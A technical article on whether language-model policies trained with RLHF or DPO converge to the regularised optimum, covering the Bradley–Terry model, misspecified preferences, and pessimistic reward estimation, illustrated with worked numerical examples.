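# Consistency of RLHF policies trained on a learned reward model

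## How a policy is learned from comparisons, and what consistency means

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements about which of two responses is better. Developers apply it after pre-training, in which a model learns to predict the next word in a large body of text. A pre-trained model writes fluently, but what it writes may be false, useless or harmful, and nobody knows how to write a formula that scores text for truth or usefulness. People find it much easier to compare two responses than to score either one. RLHF therefore collects comparisons, fits a scoring function (the reward model) to them, and trains the language model to give responses that score well.

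The scoring function is an estimate, and its estimator is consistent if it approaches the truth as comparisons accumulate. For RLHF, the practical question is whether the final language model approaches the best one available. The answer depends on what "best" means and on two assumptions, about how people choose and about which scoring functions the reward model can express.

### The data

Ye, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback for Large Language Models Fine-Tuning*, describe the data as n records. Each record contains a prompt x, two responses produced by a language model, and a person's choice between them. The model that produces the responses is called the reference policy, π_ref. In reinforcement learning, a policy is a rule of behaviour, which here means the probability π(y|x) that a model gives response y to prompt x. The reference policy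 is usually a model that developers have already trained on examples of good answers, a step called supervised fine-tuning. Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Doubly Robust Alignment for Large Language Models*, point out that in practice the responses may come from a different model than the one being trained, or from a mixed set of models.

People can disagree about the same pair, and one person can answer differently on different days, so the theory treats each choice as random. The preference function p*(x, y, y') is the probability that people prefer y to y' given prompt x. (The order of the arguments varies between papers; Ye and colleagues define p* as the probability that the second response wins.) Since one of the two must win, p*(x, y, y') and p*(x, y', y) add up to 1. This definition assumes nothing about why people choose as they do.

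### The Bradley–Terry model

Most RLHF methods then assume that a single number lies behind the choices. There is a true reward r*(x, y), which measures how good response y is as an answer to x, and the probability of preferring one response to another depends only on the difference between their rewards. A link function, which is always increasing, turns that difference into a probability. The usual choice is the logistic function σ(t) = 1/(1 + exp(−t)), and the resulting preference model is the Bradley–Terry model:

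p*(x, y, y') = σ(r*(x, y) − r*(x, y'))

Under the Bradley–Terry model, two responses with equal rewards each win half the time. A lead of 1 in reward gives a 73% chance of winning, and a lead of 2 gives 88%. Ernst Zermelo introduced the model in 1929, Bradley and Terry formalised it in 1952, and researchers have since used it for sports rankings, psychological measurement and the study of voting (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026, *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*).

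Because only differences in reward enter the formula, comparisons cannot determine the reward's level. Adding any quantity f(x) to the reward of every response to prompt x leaves all the choice probabilities unchanged. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) prove in *Direct Preference Optimization* that two reward functions that differ by such a shift also lead to the same trained policy. In any work on RLHF, recovering the true reward means recovering it up to a shift for each prompt.

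### Fitting the reward model

The reward model is a function r_θ(x, y) with adjustable parameters θ, in practice a neural network. Rafailov and colleagues describe the common construction, in which developers take the fine-tuned language model and add a final layer that outputs one number. The functions that r_θ can produce as θ varies form the reward class. Training picks the θ that makes the observed choices most probable under the Bradley–Terry formula. If y_w is the response that won a comparison and y_l the one that lost, this means minimising the logistic loss

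L(θ) = −(1/n) Σ log σ(r_θ(x, y_w) − r_θ(x, y_l))

where the sum runs over the n records. A record adds little to the loss when r_θ puts the winner far ahead and a great deal when it puts the loser far ahead. The procedure is ordinary logistic regression applied to differences in reward.

In the older applications, each tennis or chess player has a separate strength, which can be estimated only for players who have played. A reward model shares its parameters across all prompts and responses, which, as Fang and colleagues note, lets it predict preferences for responses that nobody has compared. This sharing also makes the shape of the reward class matter a great deal.

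### Training the policy

In the second stage the developer trains a policy π to earn a high score from the fitted reward while staying close to the reference policy. The objective, averaged over prompts, is

maximise E[r(x, y)] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where the expectation is over responses y that π gives. The KL divergence is the average of log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) over the same responses. It is zero when the two policies agree and grows as π moves away. The number β > 0 sets the price of moving. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty: it keeps the policy in the region where the reward model is accurate, and it prevents the policy from collapsing onto a handful of high-scoring responses.

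This problem has an exact solution. For any reward r, define the policy

π_r(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

where Z(x) is the sum of the numerator over all responses, so that the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives r(x, y) = β log(π_r(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x). Put this expression for r into the objective and, for each prompt, it becomes

β log Z(x) − β KL(π ‖ π_r)

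The first term does not involve π. The second is never positive and is zero only when π equals π_r. The best policy is therefore π_r, the reference policy with each probability multiplied by exp(r/β) and rescaled. When r is the true reward r*, this policy is the regularised optimum.

The derivation allows π to be any probability distribution over responses. In practice, the policy is a neural network, and developers train it with an algorithm such as proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which may not reach the maximum. Results on consistency generally assume exact optimisation.

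Direct preference optimization (DPO), introduced by Rafailov and colleagues, uses the closed form to avoid training a separate reward model. The rearranged formula above expresses the reward in terms of the policy. When two responses to the same prompt are compared, the term β log Z(x) cancels, so DPO does not have to compute Z(x), which is infeasible for a large language model. DPO substitutes the remaining term, β log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)), for r_θ in the logistic loss and minimises the loss directly over the policy. Its implicit reward class therefore consists of the functions β log(π_θ/π_ref) that the network can produce. If the policy is unrestricted, any reward function can be put in this form by subtracting β log Z(x). Restricting the policy also restricts the rewards that DPO can represent. Calandriello, Guo and colleagues (2024) stress in *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through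 Online Preference Optimisation* that both DPO and the two-stage method depend on the Bradley–Terry model.

### Consistency and the limit parameter

An estimator is consistent if its estimate converges to a stated target as the number of observations grows without bound. Whether an estimator is consistent therefore depends on the target, as we can see in a simpler problem.

Suppose nine in ten households in a city earn 30,000 a year and the rest earn 330,000. A researcher samples households at random and computes their average income, which converges to the true average of 60,000 as the sample grows. The true average has the smallest expected squared distance from a randomly drawn income, so the researcher has in effect minimised a loss. If the target was the city's average income, the method is consistent. Now suppose the target was the income of the typical household, the median, and the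 researcher used the average because they assumed incomes were symmetric, which would make the two equal. The estimate still converges to 60,000, but the median is 30,000, so a larger sample only makes the researcher more confident in a wrong answer.

Fitting a reward model follows the same pattern. The estimate minimises the average loss over n comparisons. As n grows, the average loss approaches the expected loss, and the estimate approaches the limit parameter

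θ̄ = the θ that minimises E[−log σ(r_θ(x, y_w) − r_θ(x, y_l))]

provided that there is only one such θ. Ye and colleagues define θ̄ in this way whether or not the assumptions hold. If they do, r_θ̄ is the true reward. If they do not, θ̄ is merely the best setting inside a class that does not contain the truth, but the estimate still converges to it. Under regularity conditions Ye and colleagues show that the bias of the estimate, measured from θ̄, shrinks in proportion to 1/n in both cases. The policy follows the reward, and at a fixed β it converges to the reference policy reweighted by exp(r_θ̄/β).

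In most of the consistency theorems for ranking that Fang and colleagues survey, the number of compared objects goes to infinity, and so does the number of unknown strengths. Here the reward class stays fixed as the number of comparisons grows, so the classical theory applies. Consistency describes only the limit, so a consistent estimator can still perform badly with the number of comparisons a developer can collect. For instance, in a model with a separate strength for every object, an object that has won all its comparisons so far receives an infinite estimate.

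### Two meanings of the optimum

Papers on RLHF use "the optimal policy" to mean either the regularised optimum, which balances true reward against the KL penalty at a fixed β, or the policy that maximises true reward with no penalty. Xu and colleagues, for example, state the goal as maximising expected true reward, then describe standard algorithms that maximise the penalised objective.

For example, suppose a prompt has only two possible responses. The better one has a true reward 1 higher than the other, but the reference policy gives it a probability of only 20%. By the closed form, the odds on the better response are its reference odds, 0.25, multiplied by exp(1/β). With β = 1, the regularised optimum gives it a probability of about 40%, so the worse response is still more likely. That probability rises to 65% with β = 0.5 and to above 99.9% with β = 0.1. As β goes to zero, all the probability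 moves to the response with the highest reward among those π_ref can produce. If several responses tie for the highest reward, they share the probability in proportion to their reference probabilities.

More comparisons don't close this gap. In the example, a policy trained with β = 1 on unlimited data from perfectly modelled choosers is consistent for the regularised optimum, but it still gives the worse response 60% of the time. Its regret against the outright maximiser, meaning its shortfall in true reward, is 0.6. Ye and colleagues write that the regret at θ̄ is zero under correct specification. With β fixed, that holds in general only if regret is measured against the regularised optimum.

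The distinction also clears up a dispute about whether DPO and RLHF have the same objective. Under the Bradley–Terry model, with unlimited data, they have the same optimum. The expected DPO loss for a pair is smallest when the implied reward difference equals the true one, and the policy with that property is the regularised optimum, whichever response it favours. Calandriello and colleagues likewise state that the two methods have the same minimiser at the population level. *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) disagrees, concluding that the objectives differ when the regularised optimum favours the response that people like less. This can happen, as the example with β = 1 shows, but it is a reason to be dissatisfied with the shared target when the reference policy is poor. The paper also argues that DPO's gradients become weak in such cases, which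 could make the target harder to reach but would not change it.

### The two assumptions and how they fail

A model is correctly specified if some setting of its parameters matches the truth, and misspecified otherwise. Ye and colleagues note that the learned policy's consistency relies on both the preference model and the reward model being correctly specified. They then distinguish the ways correct specification can fail.

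**The link function may be wrong.** People may choose according to a difference in rewards, but the curve that turns that difference into a probability may not be logistic. The Thurstone–Mosteller model, which Fang and colleagues list among the alternatives, uses the normal distribution's curve. The two curves are hard to tell apart in the middle of the range. If A beats B 73% of the time and B beats C 73% of the time, then A beats C 88% of the time under the logistic link and 89% under the normal link. Careless labelling causes a larger departure from the logistic curve. If annotators press the wrong button in a fixed share of cases, whatever the pair, the recorded choices still depend only on the reward difference, but the probability of winning no longer approaches 0 or 1 as the difference grows, as it would under the logistic curve.

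Some preferences cannot be expressed as reward differences, whatever link function is used. The simplest case is a cycle, in which people mostly prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. A reward function would have to rank A above B, B above C, and C above A, which is impossible. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) attributes such cycles to comparisons in which different attributes dominate, and lists disagreement between annotators as another source of violations. Disagreement can produce a cycle even if each annotator's preferences are consistent. If three equal groups rank the responses A-B-C, B-C-A, and C-A-B, then two thirds of the pooled annotators prefer A to B, two thirds B to C, and two thirds C to A.

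Preferences can also fail this test without forming a cycle. With any increasing link, if A usually beats B and B usually beats C, then A must beat C with a probability at least as high as the larger of those two. Preferences violate this rule if A beats B 90% of the time and B beats C 90% of the time, but A beats C only 60% of the time. Fang and colleagues explain the restriction by noting that ten responses form 45 pairs, each with its own probability, while a model based on reward differences has only nine free numbers to fit them.

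Ye et al. and Xu et al. both list perfect rationality among the unrealistic assumptions behind Bradley–Terry. However, the model treats every choice as random, so an annotator can give different answers on different days without contradicting it. Annotators violate the model only if their choice probabilities don't follow the pattern it assumes.

**A true reward outside the reward class.** People's choices follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly, but no setting of θ reproduces r*. For example, a reward model whose score can only rise or fall steadily with response length cannot represent the preferences of people who like medium-length answers best. DPO fails in the same way when no policy the network can represent matches the regularised optimum. *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) likewise distinguishes a policy class too narrow for an existing reward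 from the previous problem, in which there is no reward to represent. A larger network can help only when the policy class is too narrow.

Xu and colleagues add misspecification of the reference policy, which occurs when the policy used in the formulas differs from the one that generated the responses. Ye and colleagues leave this out of their remark because they mostly treat π_ref as known.

The remark comes without a proof, and the theorems that Ye and colleagues prove concern a new estimator of their own. Rafailov and colleagues say only that DPO has consistency properties under suitable assumptions about the data. Correct specification of both models is sufficient by standard arguments about maximum likelihood, but it is not necessary. If people follow the normal link in the earlier example of a prompt with two responses, a true lead of 1 wins 84% of comparisons, and a logistic fit estimates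 the lead as 1.67. At β = 1, the policy then converges to giving the better response 57% of the time, whereas the regularised optimum gives it 40% of the time. As β goes to zero, however, both probabilities approach 100%, so the wrong link does no harm.

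## The proof of convergence when both models are correct

If people choose according to the Bradley–Terry model and the reward class contains the true reward, the learned policy converges to the regularised optimum as the number of comparisons grows. The proof has four steps. The second uses both assumptions, and the third uses the logistic link again.

### Step 1: the estimate converges to the limit parameter

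Suppose that the n records are independent draws from one distribution, that θ ranges over a closed and bounded set, and that r_θ is bounded and changes continuously with θ. Let Δ be the largest gap, over all θ, between the average loss on the data and the expected loss. Then Δ shrinks to zero as n grows, by a uniform law of large numbers.

The estimate θ̂ has the lowest average loss, so its average loss is no higher than that of θ̄. Replacing an average loss with the expected loss changes it by at most Δ, and the argument makes this replacement twice:

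expected loss at θ̂ ≤ expected loss at θ̄ + 2Δ

If θ̄ is the only minimiser, every parameter outside a small neighbourhood of θ̄ has an expected loss that exceeds the minimum by at least a fixed margin. Once 2Δ falls below that margin, θ̂ must lie inside the neighbourhood.

This argument does not assume that the choice model is correct or that the reward class contains the true reward, so the estimate converges even when both models are wrong. A neural network never has a single best θ, because swapping two hidden units changes the parameters but not the function, so θ̂ approaches the set of minimisers. When both models are correct, this is harmless because all the minimisers predict the same choice probabilities.

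### Step 2: the fitted probabilities equal the true ones

Take one prompt and one pair of responses. Write p* for the true probability that the first response wins and p_θ for the probability that the reward model predicts. The expected loss on this pair is

−p* log p_θ − (1 − p*) log(1 − p_θ) = H(p*) + KL(p* ‖ p_θ)

The entropy H(p*) does not depend on θ. The KL term compares two biased coins with chances p* and p_θ of landing heads, and it is zero only when p_θ = p*. The overall expected loss averages these terms over pairs, weighting each pair by how often it appears in the data. *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) uses this decomposition to show that the true parameter minimises the expected loss even when the reward is a nonlinear function of θ. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison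 Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) derives the decomposition without assuming that a reward exists. In general, minimising the expected logistic loss selects the member of the class whose preference probabilities are closest to p* in average KL divergence.

If the preference model is correct, p* equals σ applied to a difference in r*. If the reward class also contains r*, some θ* reproduces p* on every pair, so the average KL divergence is zero at θ*. It must then be zero at any other minimiser θ̄ too, so p_θ̄ equals p* on every pair that the data can contain. If either assumption fails, there may be no θ that brings the average to zero.

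*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) describes an annotator pool that satisfies the first assumption. Each annotator adds a personal bias to the true reward of each response and picks the response with the higher total. If the biases are independent and follow a Gumbel distribution with a common spread, their differences follow a logistic distribution, and the pool as a whole obeys the Bradley–Terry model. Normally distributed biases produce the normal link instead. On this reading, the assumption is about how annotators' disagreements are distributed.

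A developer can also satisfy the first assumption by design. Pukdee and colleagues prove that comparisons exactly follow the Bradley–Terry model if the winning and losing responses are drawn independently, given the prompt, from two separate generators. The reward is then the logarithm of the ratio between the two generators' probabilities. This reward reflects what people want only if the generators do.

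### Step 3: inverting the link recovers the reward up to a constant

The logistic function is strictly increasing, so it has an inverse, log(p/(1 − p)). Applying the inverse to both sides of p_θ̄ = p* gives, for every pair that the data can contain,

r_θ̄(x, y) − r_θ̄(x, y') = r*(x, y) − r*(x, y')

In other words, the discrepancy r_θ̄ − r* is the same at y as at y'. Now draw the responses to a prompt as points and join any two that annotators may compare. The discrepancy stays the same along every line, and therefore along every path. If the graph is connected, a single number c(x) covers all the responses:

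r_θ̄(x, y) = r*(x, y) + c(x)

The conclusion fails without connectivity. Suppose annotators compare A with B and C with D, but never a member of one pair with a member of the other. Raising the rewards of both C and D by 100 doesn't change the preference probabilities within either pair, so even unlimited data can't determine which pair contains the best response. Comparisons of B with C would remove this ambiguity.

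Step 3 requires connectivity among the pairs that could be drawn. This holds if both responses are independent samples from π_ref, because any two responses that π_ref can produce may then be compared. In actual datasets, Sun and colleagues point out, N responses typically yield only N/2 comparisons because each response appears once, whereas estimating N separate scores takes at least on the order of N log N comparisons. The graph of such a dataset consists of isolated pairs, so the reward model has to link them through its shared parameters. For a reward that is linear in known features, Zhu and colleagues replace connectivity with the condition that the feature differences between compared responses point in enough directions to determine θ.

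### Step 4: the constant cancels in the policy

Substituting r* + c(x) into the closed form from the previous section multiplies both the numerator and Z(x) by exp(c(x)/β), so the ratio is unchanged. The policy for r_θ̄ is therefore the regularised optimum. Since the closed form is continuous in the reward, the policy computed from θ̂ converges to this optimum.

Sun and colleagues favour comparing responses to different prompts because, they argue, such pairs tend to differ more in quality and are easier to label correctly. These comparisons would also show how c(x) varies between prompts, but they would not change the limiting policy.

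The proof carries over to DPO, whose implicit reward β log(π_θ/π_ref) takes the place of r_θ.

### What an error in the reward costs

No finite dataset recovers the reward exactly. Suppose that the learned reward r̂ is within ε of r* everywhere, once the constant c(x) is subtracted. Let J(π) be the regularised objective under r*, and let Ĵ(π) be the same objective under r̂ − c. The KL terms are identical, and the expected rewards differ by at most ε, so J and Ĵ differ by at most ε for every policy. If π* maximises J and π̂ maximises Ĵ, then

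J(π*) − J(π̂) = [J(π*) − Ĵ(π*)] + [Ĵ(π*) − Ĵ(π̂)] + [Ĵ(π̂) − J(π̂)] ≤ ε + 0 + ε

The regularised regret is at most 2ε. This bound holds for every β, including zero, where it limits the ordinary regret of a policy that maximises reward without regularisation. If training stops short of the maximum of Ĵ, the shortfall is added to the bound.

At a fixed β, small reward errors cause much less regret than this. The objective equals β log Z(x) − β KL(π ‖ π*) for each prompt, so the regret is exactly β KL(π̂ ‖ π*). The learned policy π̂ is the optimum π* reweighted by exp(e/β), where the reward error e lies between −ε and ε. A standard variance argument bounds the KL divergence by (ε/β)²/2, and so the regret by ε²/(2β). Because this bound is quadratic in ε, the regret shrinks like 1/n if the error shrinks like 1/√n, as it does in ordinary parametric models.

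### An example with two responses

Suppose a prompt has two possible responses, which the reference policy gives equally often. The better one has a true reward 2 higher, and β is 0.5. People choose the better response σ(2) = 88.1% of the time. The optimal regularised policy gives it with odds of exp(2/0.5), or about 55 to 1, which is 98.2% of the time. The policy favours the better response more strongly than people do because a β below 1 magnifies the reward gap. At β = 1, it would give the better response exactly as often as people choose it.

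The maximum likelihood estimate of the gap is log(p̂/(1 − p̂)), where p̂ is the observed share of wins. Its standard error is about 1/√(n p*(1 − p*)), which is 0.098 for 1,000 comparisons. The 95% interval for the gap runs from 1.81 to 2.19. Doubling the endpoints and applying σ gives the interval for the policy.

| Comparisons | 95% interval for the gap | 95% interval for the policy's share on the better response |
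|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.40 to 2.60 | 94.2% to 99.5% |
| 1,000 | 1.81 to 2.19 | 97.4% to 98.8% |
| 10,000 | 1.94 to 2.06 | 98.0% to 98.4% |

At the lower end of the middle row, the gap is off by 0.19. Choosing c(x) to split the error evenly makes ε about 0.096. The first bound then allows a regret of 0.19 and the second a regret of 0.009. The actual regret is 0.0008. If annotators sometimes pressed the wrong button, the intervals would still narrow with more data, but around the wrong share.

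The approximation fails for very small samples. With ten comparisons, there is a 28% chance that the better response wins them all. The estimated gap is then infinite, and the policy never gives the other response. Fang and colleagues cite the general condition, which Ford proved in 1957. Separate scores have a finite and unique estimate only if, for every way of dividing the objects into two groups, each group contains an object that has beaten one in the other. This is stricter than connectivity because it depends on which objects won as well as which were compared.

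### Conditions beyond the two assumptions

Step 3 fixes the reward only for responses that the data can contain, so the data must cover every response that π_ref can produce. If the compared responses came from a model that never refuses a request, but π_ref sometimes does, the learned reward for a refusal is an extrapolation. The data doesn't have to cover any other responses, because the regularised optimum gives zero probability to anything that π_ref cannot produce.

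Analyses of the Bradley–Terry model usually assume that the outcomes are independent once the pairs are fixed. Fang and colleagues note that this implicitly requires the choice of pairs to be unrelated to the strengths of the objects. Some kinds of dependence do not prevent the estimate from converging. For InstructGPT, OpenAI's instruction-following model of 2022, labellers ranked several responses at once, and developers split each ranking of K responses into K(K − 1)/2 pairs. Pairs from the same ranking are not independent. Zhu and colleagues prove that the estimate still converges if the rankings follow the Plackett–Luce model, which extends Bradley–Terry to more than two items, although it is less precise in large samples than an estimate that treats each ranking as a whole. Their simulations with K = 4 and K = 9 are consistent with this. Relying on a few annotators is a more serious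 problem. If ten people supply all the labels, collecting more labels from them reveals only those ten people's preferences, even if the policy is meant to serve others too.

Step 1 assumes that θ̂ exactly minimises the average loss. If training ends slightly above the minimum, the inequality gains an extra term equal to the excess, which must vanish as n grows. Sun and colleagues include this condition in their theorem on feed-forward networks that compute a reward from a fixed embedding, a list of numbers that summarises a prompt and response. If the true reward is smooth enough in the embedding, the fitted reward differences converge to the true ones over a large part of the space. The error in a reward difference is roughly the error in the preference probability p divided by p(1 − p). This multiplies the error by 4 when the responses are evenly matched and by about 150 when one response's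 reward is higher by 5. Comparisons between responses of similar quality are therefore much more informative about the size of the reward difference.

Zhu and colleagues could not obtain such a result for nonlinear rewards in general. Their error bound contains a term that depends on the curvature of r_θ and does not shrink with more data, and they leave removing it as an open problem. This doesn't contradict Step 1, which proves convergence but gives no rate.

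The proof assumes that the policy class contains the regularised optimum. If it does not, every policy in the class has regret of at least β times the smallest KL divergence from a policy in the class to the optimum.

### A correct model that yields a bad policy

All these guarantees concern the limit. Zhu and colleagues construct a case in which both models are correct and the policy is still poor, however large n is. They assume Bradley–Terry choices and a linear reward, r_θ(x, y) = θ·φ(x, y), where φ is a known list of d features. In a language model, φ would be the pre-trained network without its last layer. They keep φ fixed, although developers usually continue training it along with the reward, and assume that θ* is one of the allowed parameters.

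Under these assumptions maximum likelihood works in one important sense. With probability at least 1 − δ, and with enough variety in the compared features, the root-mean-square error of the fitted reward differences, over the pairs in the dataset, is at most

C √((d + log(1/δ)) / (γ² n))

where C is a constant and γ is the value of p(1 − p) at the largest reward difference that the class allows. The error vanishes as n grows. But it is an average over the pairs in the dataset, and an average can hide a bad error on a rare pair.

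The construction has one prompt, four responses and true parameters θ* = (−1, 0.1, 0.9).

| Response | Features | Reward in terms of θ | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 1, 0) | θ₁ + θ₂ | −0.9 |
| B | (1, 0, 0) | θ₁ | −1 |
| C | (0, 0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| D | (0, 1, 0) | θ₂ | 0.1 |

Annotators compare A with B n − 1 times and B with C once. The first set of comparisons gives a precise estimate of θ₂, the difference between A and B. Only the comparison of B with C gives information about θ₁. B is worse than C by 1, but it still wins with probability σ(−1), about 27%. When B wins, the maximum likelihood estimate of θ₁ is positive, and A scores higher than D. A greedy policy, which always gives the response with the highest estimated reward, then picks A or B and loses at least 1 compared with D.

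Zhu and colleagues conclude that the expected regret is at least 0.1 for every n above 1. Their proof also requires B to win at least 45% of its comparisons with A, but this condition is unnecessary because a positive θ₁ alone puts A above D. Dropping it raises the lower bound on expected regret to 0.27. They also simulated the example 100 times at each of several sample sizes from 10 to 500. As expected, the average error on the compared pairs fell as the sample size grew, but the greedy policy did not improve.

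The construction does not contradict the four-step proof, because the proof assumes that the records are draws from a single distribution. In the construction they are not, since the share of comparisons between B and C falls as 1/n. If that share were fixed at one in a thousand, 100,000 comparisons would include about 100 between B and C. The estimate of θ₁, whose true value is −1, would then have a standard error of about 0.23, and the mistake would almost never happen. After only 1,000 comparisons, though, the developer would have about one between B and C, which is much the same position as in the construction.

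This is why correct specification is not enough in finite samples. A preference dataset for a language model always contains few comparisons for some kinds of response, and a policy that maximises the estimated reward favours whichever of these have had their reward overestimated by chance. Zhu and colleagues link their result to an earlier finding by Gao and colleagues that the true reward first rises and then falls as training against a learned reward continues.

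### Pessimism and the KL penalty

As a remedy, Zhu and colleagues propose judging each policy by the worst reward consistent with the data. Their algorithm first fits θ̂ by maximum likelihood and draws a confidence region around it, wide in the directions that the data barely cover. It then scores each policy by its lowest expected reward over the parameters in the region and selects the policy with the highest score.

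In the four-response example, the scores of A and B depend on θ₁. The region is very wide in θ₁, so their worst-case scores are low. The score of D depends only on θ₂, which n − 1 comparisons have measured. The pessimistic policy therefore chooses D, or at worst C while θ₂ is still uncertain, and its regret shrinks like 1/√n. Although no annotator ever saw D, the data cover it because its features equal the difference between those of A and B.

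In general, the regret of the pessimistic policy is at most a constant times the estimation error above times a coverage coefficient. The coefficient measures how well the compared pairs determine the reward of the best policy relative to a reference point, which is needed because comparisons provide information only about differences in reward. Zhu and colleagues suggest using the most common feature vector in the data as the reference point. The data need not include bad responses, since a poor estimate of their reward only makes the algorithm avoid them. Zhu and colleagues also prove that, across problems with a given coverage, no method can improve on this rate by more than a constant factor.

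The KL penalty can be seen as a practical form of pessimism, since it keeps the policy near responses that the data contain. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF*, prove that at a fixed β no further pessimism is necessary. They assume rewards between 0 and 1, Bradley–Terry choices and a finite reward class containing r*. The policy computed directly from the maximum likelihood fit then reaches a given regularised regret after a number of comparisons inversely proportional to that regret. Their proof relies on the policy's closed form, which keeps the probability of every response within a factor of exp(1/β) of its reference probability. A response that π_ref rarely gives therefore cannot dominate the policy, as it could if β were zero.

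The guarantee weakens quickly as β falls. The required number of comparisons contains a factor of 6 exp(2/β + 1)/β, which is about 120 at β = 1 and 80 billion at β = 0.1. It also contains a coverage coefficient, the largest ratio between how often π_ref would produce a pair of responses and how often the dataset contains that pair. If the dataset lacks even one pair that π_ref could produce, the coefficient is infinite.

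The four-response example fails this condition because D never appears, and the learned policy can still be far from the regularised optimum despite the penalty. Suppose the reference policy gives each response a quarter of the time, β = 0.5, and n is large. If B wins its one comparison with C, the estimate of θ₁ rises to about 1.36, the highest value the bounds on θ allow. The learned policy then gives A and B together 94% of the time, compared with 12% for the regularised optimum.

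Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that their algorithm may not be directly usable for neural networks, since nobody has a practical confidence region for billions of parameters. Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, approximate it by training the reward model a second time. Their method draws several responses from a base policy, keeps the one with the highest estimated reward, and adjusts the reward model to lower the score of these winners relative to a reference policy, while still requiring it to predict the human choices. Summaries of online posts picked using the adjusted model beat human-written ones 39.2% of the time, up from 32.0% with the original model. The improvement fits the theory, but the accompanying theorem, like that of Zhu and colleagues, guarantees performance comparable only to policies that the dataset covers.

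### Why the assumptions are sufficient but not necessary

A policy that maximises the learned reward with no KL penalty depends only on which response that reward ranks highest for each prompt. If r_θ̄ and r* have the same top response for every prompt, the limiting policy has zero regret, even if the two rewards differ on other responses. Sun and colleagues make a similar argument for what they call order consistency. They argue that any increasing transformation of the true reward is enough for choosing the best response, even if the predicted probabilities are all wrong. They also show that a model whose rankings agree closely enough with the annotators' choices will mostly rank responses correctly. They assume that a true reward exists and that annotators pick the better response at least half the time, and more reliably as the difference in reward grows.

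If the best response's true reward exceeds every other response's by more than 2ε, and the learned reward is off by at most ε for every response, the best response also has the highest learned reward. A policy that always chooses the response with the highest learned reward therefore has zero regret.

At a fixed β, the learned policy can differ from the regularised optimum even when the best response has the highest fitted reward. Suppose three responses have true rewards of 2, 1 and 0, and fitted rewards of 3, 0 and 1. A policy that always picks the response with the highest fitted reward would still choose the best one. But with equal reference probabilities and β = 1, the regularised optimum gives the three responses 67%, 24% and 9% of the time, while the learned policy gives them 84%, 4% and 11% of the time.

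## What the policy converges to when the preference model is wrong

If people don't choose according to the Bradley–Terry model, there may be no parameter θ* that reproduces every preference probability. At a fixed β the policy still converges, but its limit depends on both how people choose and which pairs of responses the developer shows them. To separate this problem from that of a narrow reward class, suppose the reward model can give any score to each response to each prompt.

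### The closest Bradley–Terry model

The decomposition in Step 2 of the proof shows that training finds the Bradley–Terry model closest to p* in average KL divergence, whatever p* is. Pukdee and colleagues call this model a projection of p*. When no Bradley–Terry model matches p* exactly, a better fit on one pair means a worse fit on another, and training gives the most weight to the pairs that annotators see most often. Two developers who ask the same people about different pairs can therefore learn different rewards, and collecting more comparisons of the same kind will not remove the difference.

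Pukdee and colleagues tested the theorem on artificial data with 16 items. They distorted the preference probabilities so that no reward could reproduce them, but kept the closest Bradley–Terry model the same. As the sample grew from 128 to 131,072 comparisons, the fitted reward converged toward that model, with the distance between them falling from 0.25 to 0.07, much as it did with undistorted data (0.24 to 0.10). But the closest model still gets the distorted preferences wrong, and the average error in the predicted preference probabilities fell only from 10.2 to 6.6 percentage points, compared with 6.9 to 2.8 for undistorted data.

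They also give an exact condition for p* to have the Bradley–Terry form. There must be a positive strength h(x, y) for each response such that, for every pair in the data,

p*(x, y, y') / p*(x, y', y) = h(x, y) / h(x, y')

The reward is then log h. If we go round a loop of responses, from A to B to C and back to A, and multiply the odds at each step, the strengths cancel and the product is 1, so the log-odds add up to zero. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, proves that, conversely, if the comparisons form a connected graph and the log-odds add up to zero round every loop, a reward exists that reproduces them exactly.

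This test can fail only if the data contain loops. The datasets of isolated pairs described earlier have none, so an unrestricted reward fits them perfectly whatever people prefer, and that fit is no evidence for the preference model. Pukdee and colleagues suggest looking instead at how the pairs were produced. For example, the Bradley–Terry form may fail if developers create the preferred response by editing the rejected one, because the two are then not independent.

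### A wrong link

The mildest failure is a link that isn't logistic. Take the earlier example of two responses that the reference policy gives equally often, with a reward gap of 2 and β = 0.5. Suppose annotators press the wrong button in 10% of comparisons. The better response should win 88.1% of the time, but its recorded share is

0.9 × 0.881 + 0.1 × 0.119 = 0.805

Under the logistic fit, a share of 80.5% corresponds to a reward gap of log(0.805/0.195) = 1.42. The policy therefore converges to giving the better response 94.4% of the time instead of 98.2%.

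With two responses, a developer cannot detect the error from the data, because one fitted gap can always match one win rate. The policy is the same one that the true gap would produce at β = 0.71, so a developer who adjusts β by looking at the trained policy's answers could correct the error without knowing about it.

The error becomes visible with three responses. Suppose A, B and C have true rewards of 4, 2 and 0, and annotators compare all three pairs equally often, with the same 10% error rate.

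| Pair | True gap | Recorded win rate | Log-odds | Fitted gap | Fitted win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 2 | 80.5% | 1.42 | 1.215 | 77.1% |
| B over C | 2 | 80.5% | 1.42 | 1.215 | 77.1% |
| A over C | 4 | 88.6% | 2.05 | 2.43 | 91.9% |

Under the Bradley–Terry model, the log-odds of A over C would be 1.42 + 1.42 = 2.83 (summed before rounding). The recorded value is only 2.05, because button errors cap every recorded win rate at 90%, and so every recorded log-odds at 2.20, however large the true gap. The fit therefore understates the small recorded gaps and overstates the large one. With equal reference probabilities and β = 0.5, the regularised optimum gives A 98.2% of the time and B 1.8%, whereas the learned policy converges to 91.3% for A, 8.0% for B and 0.7% for C.

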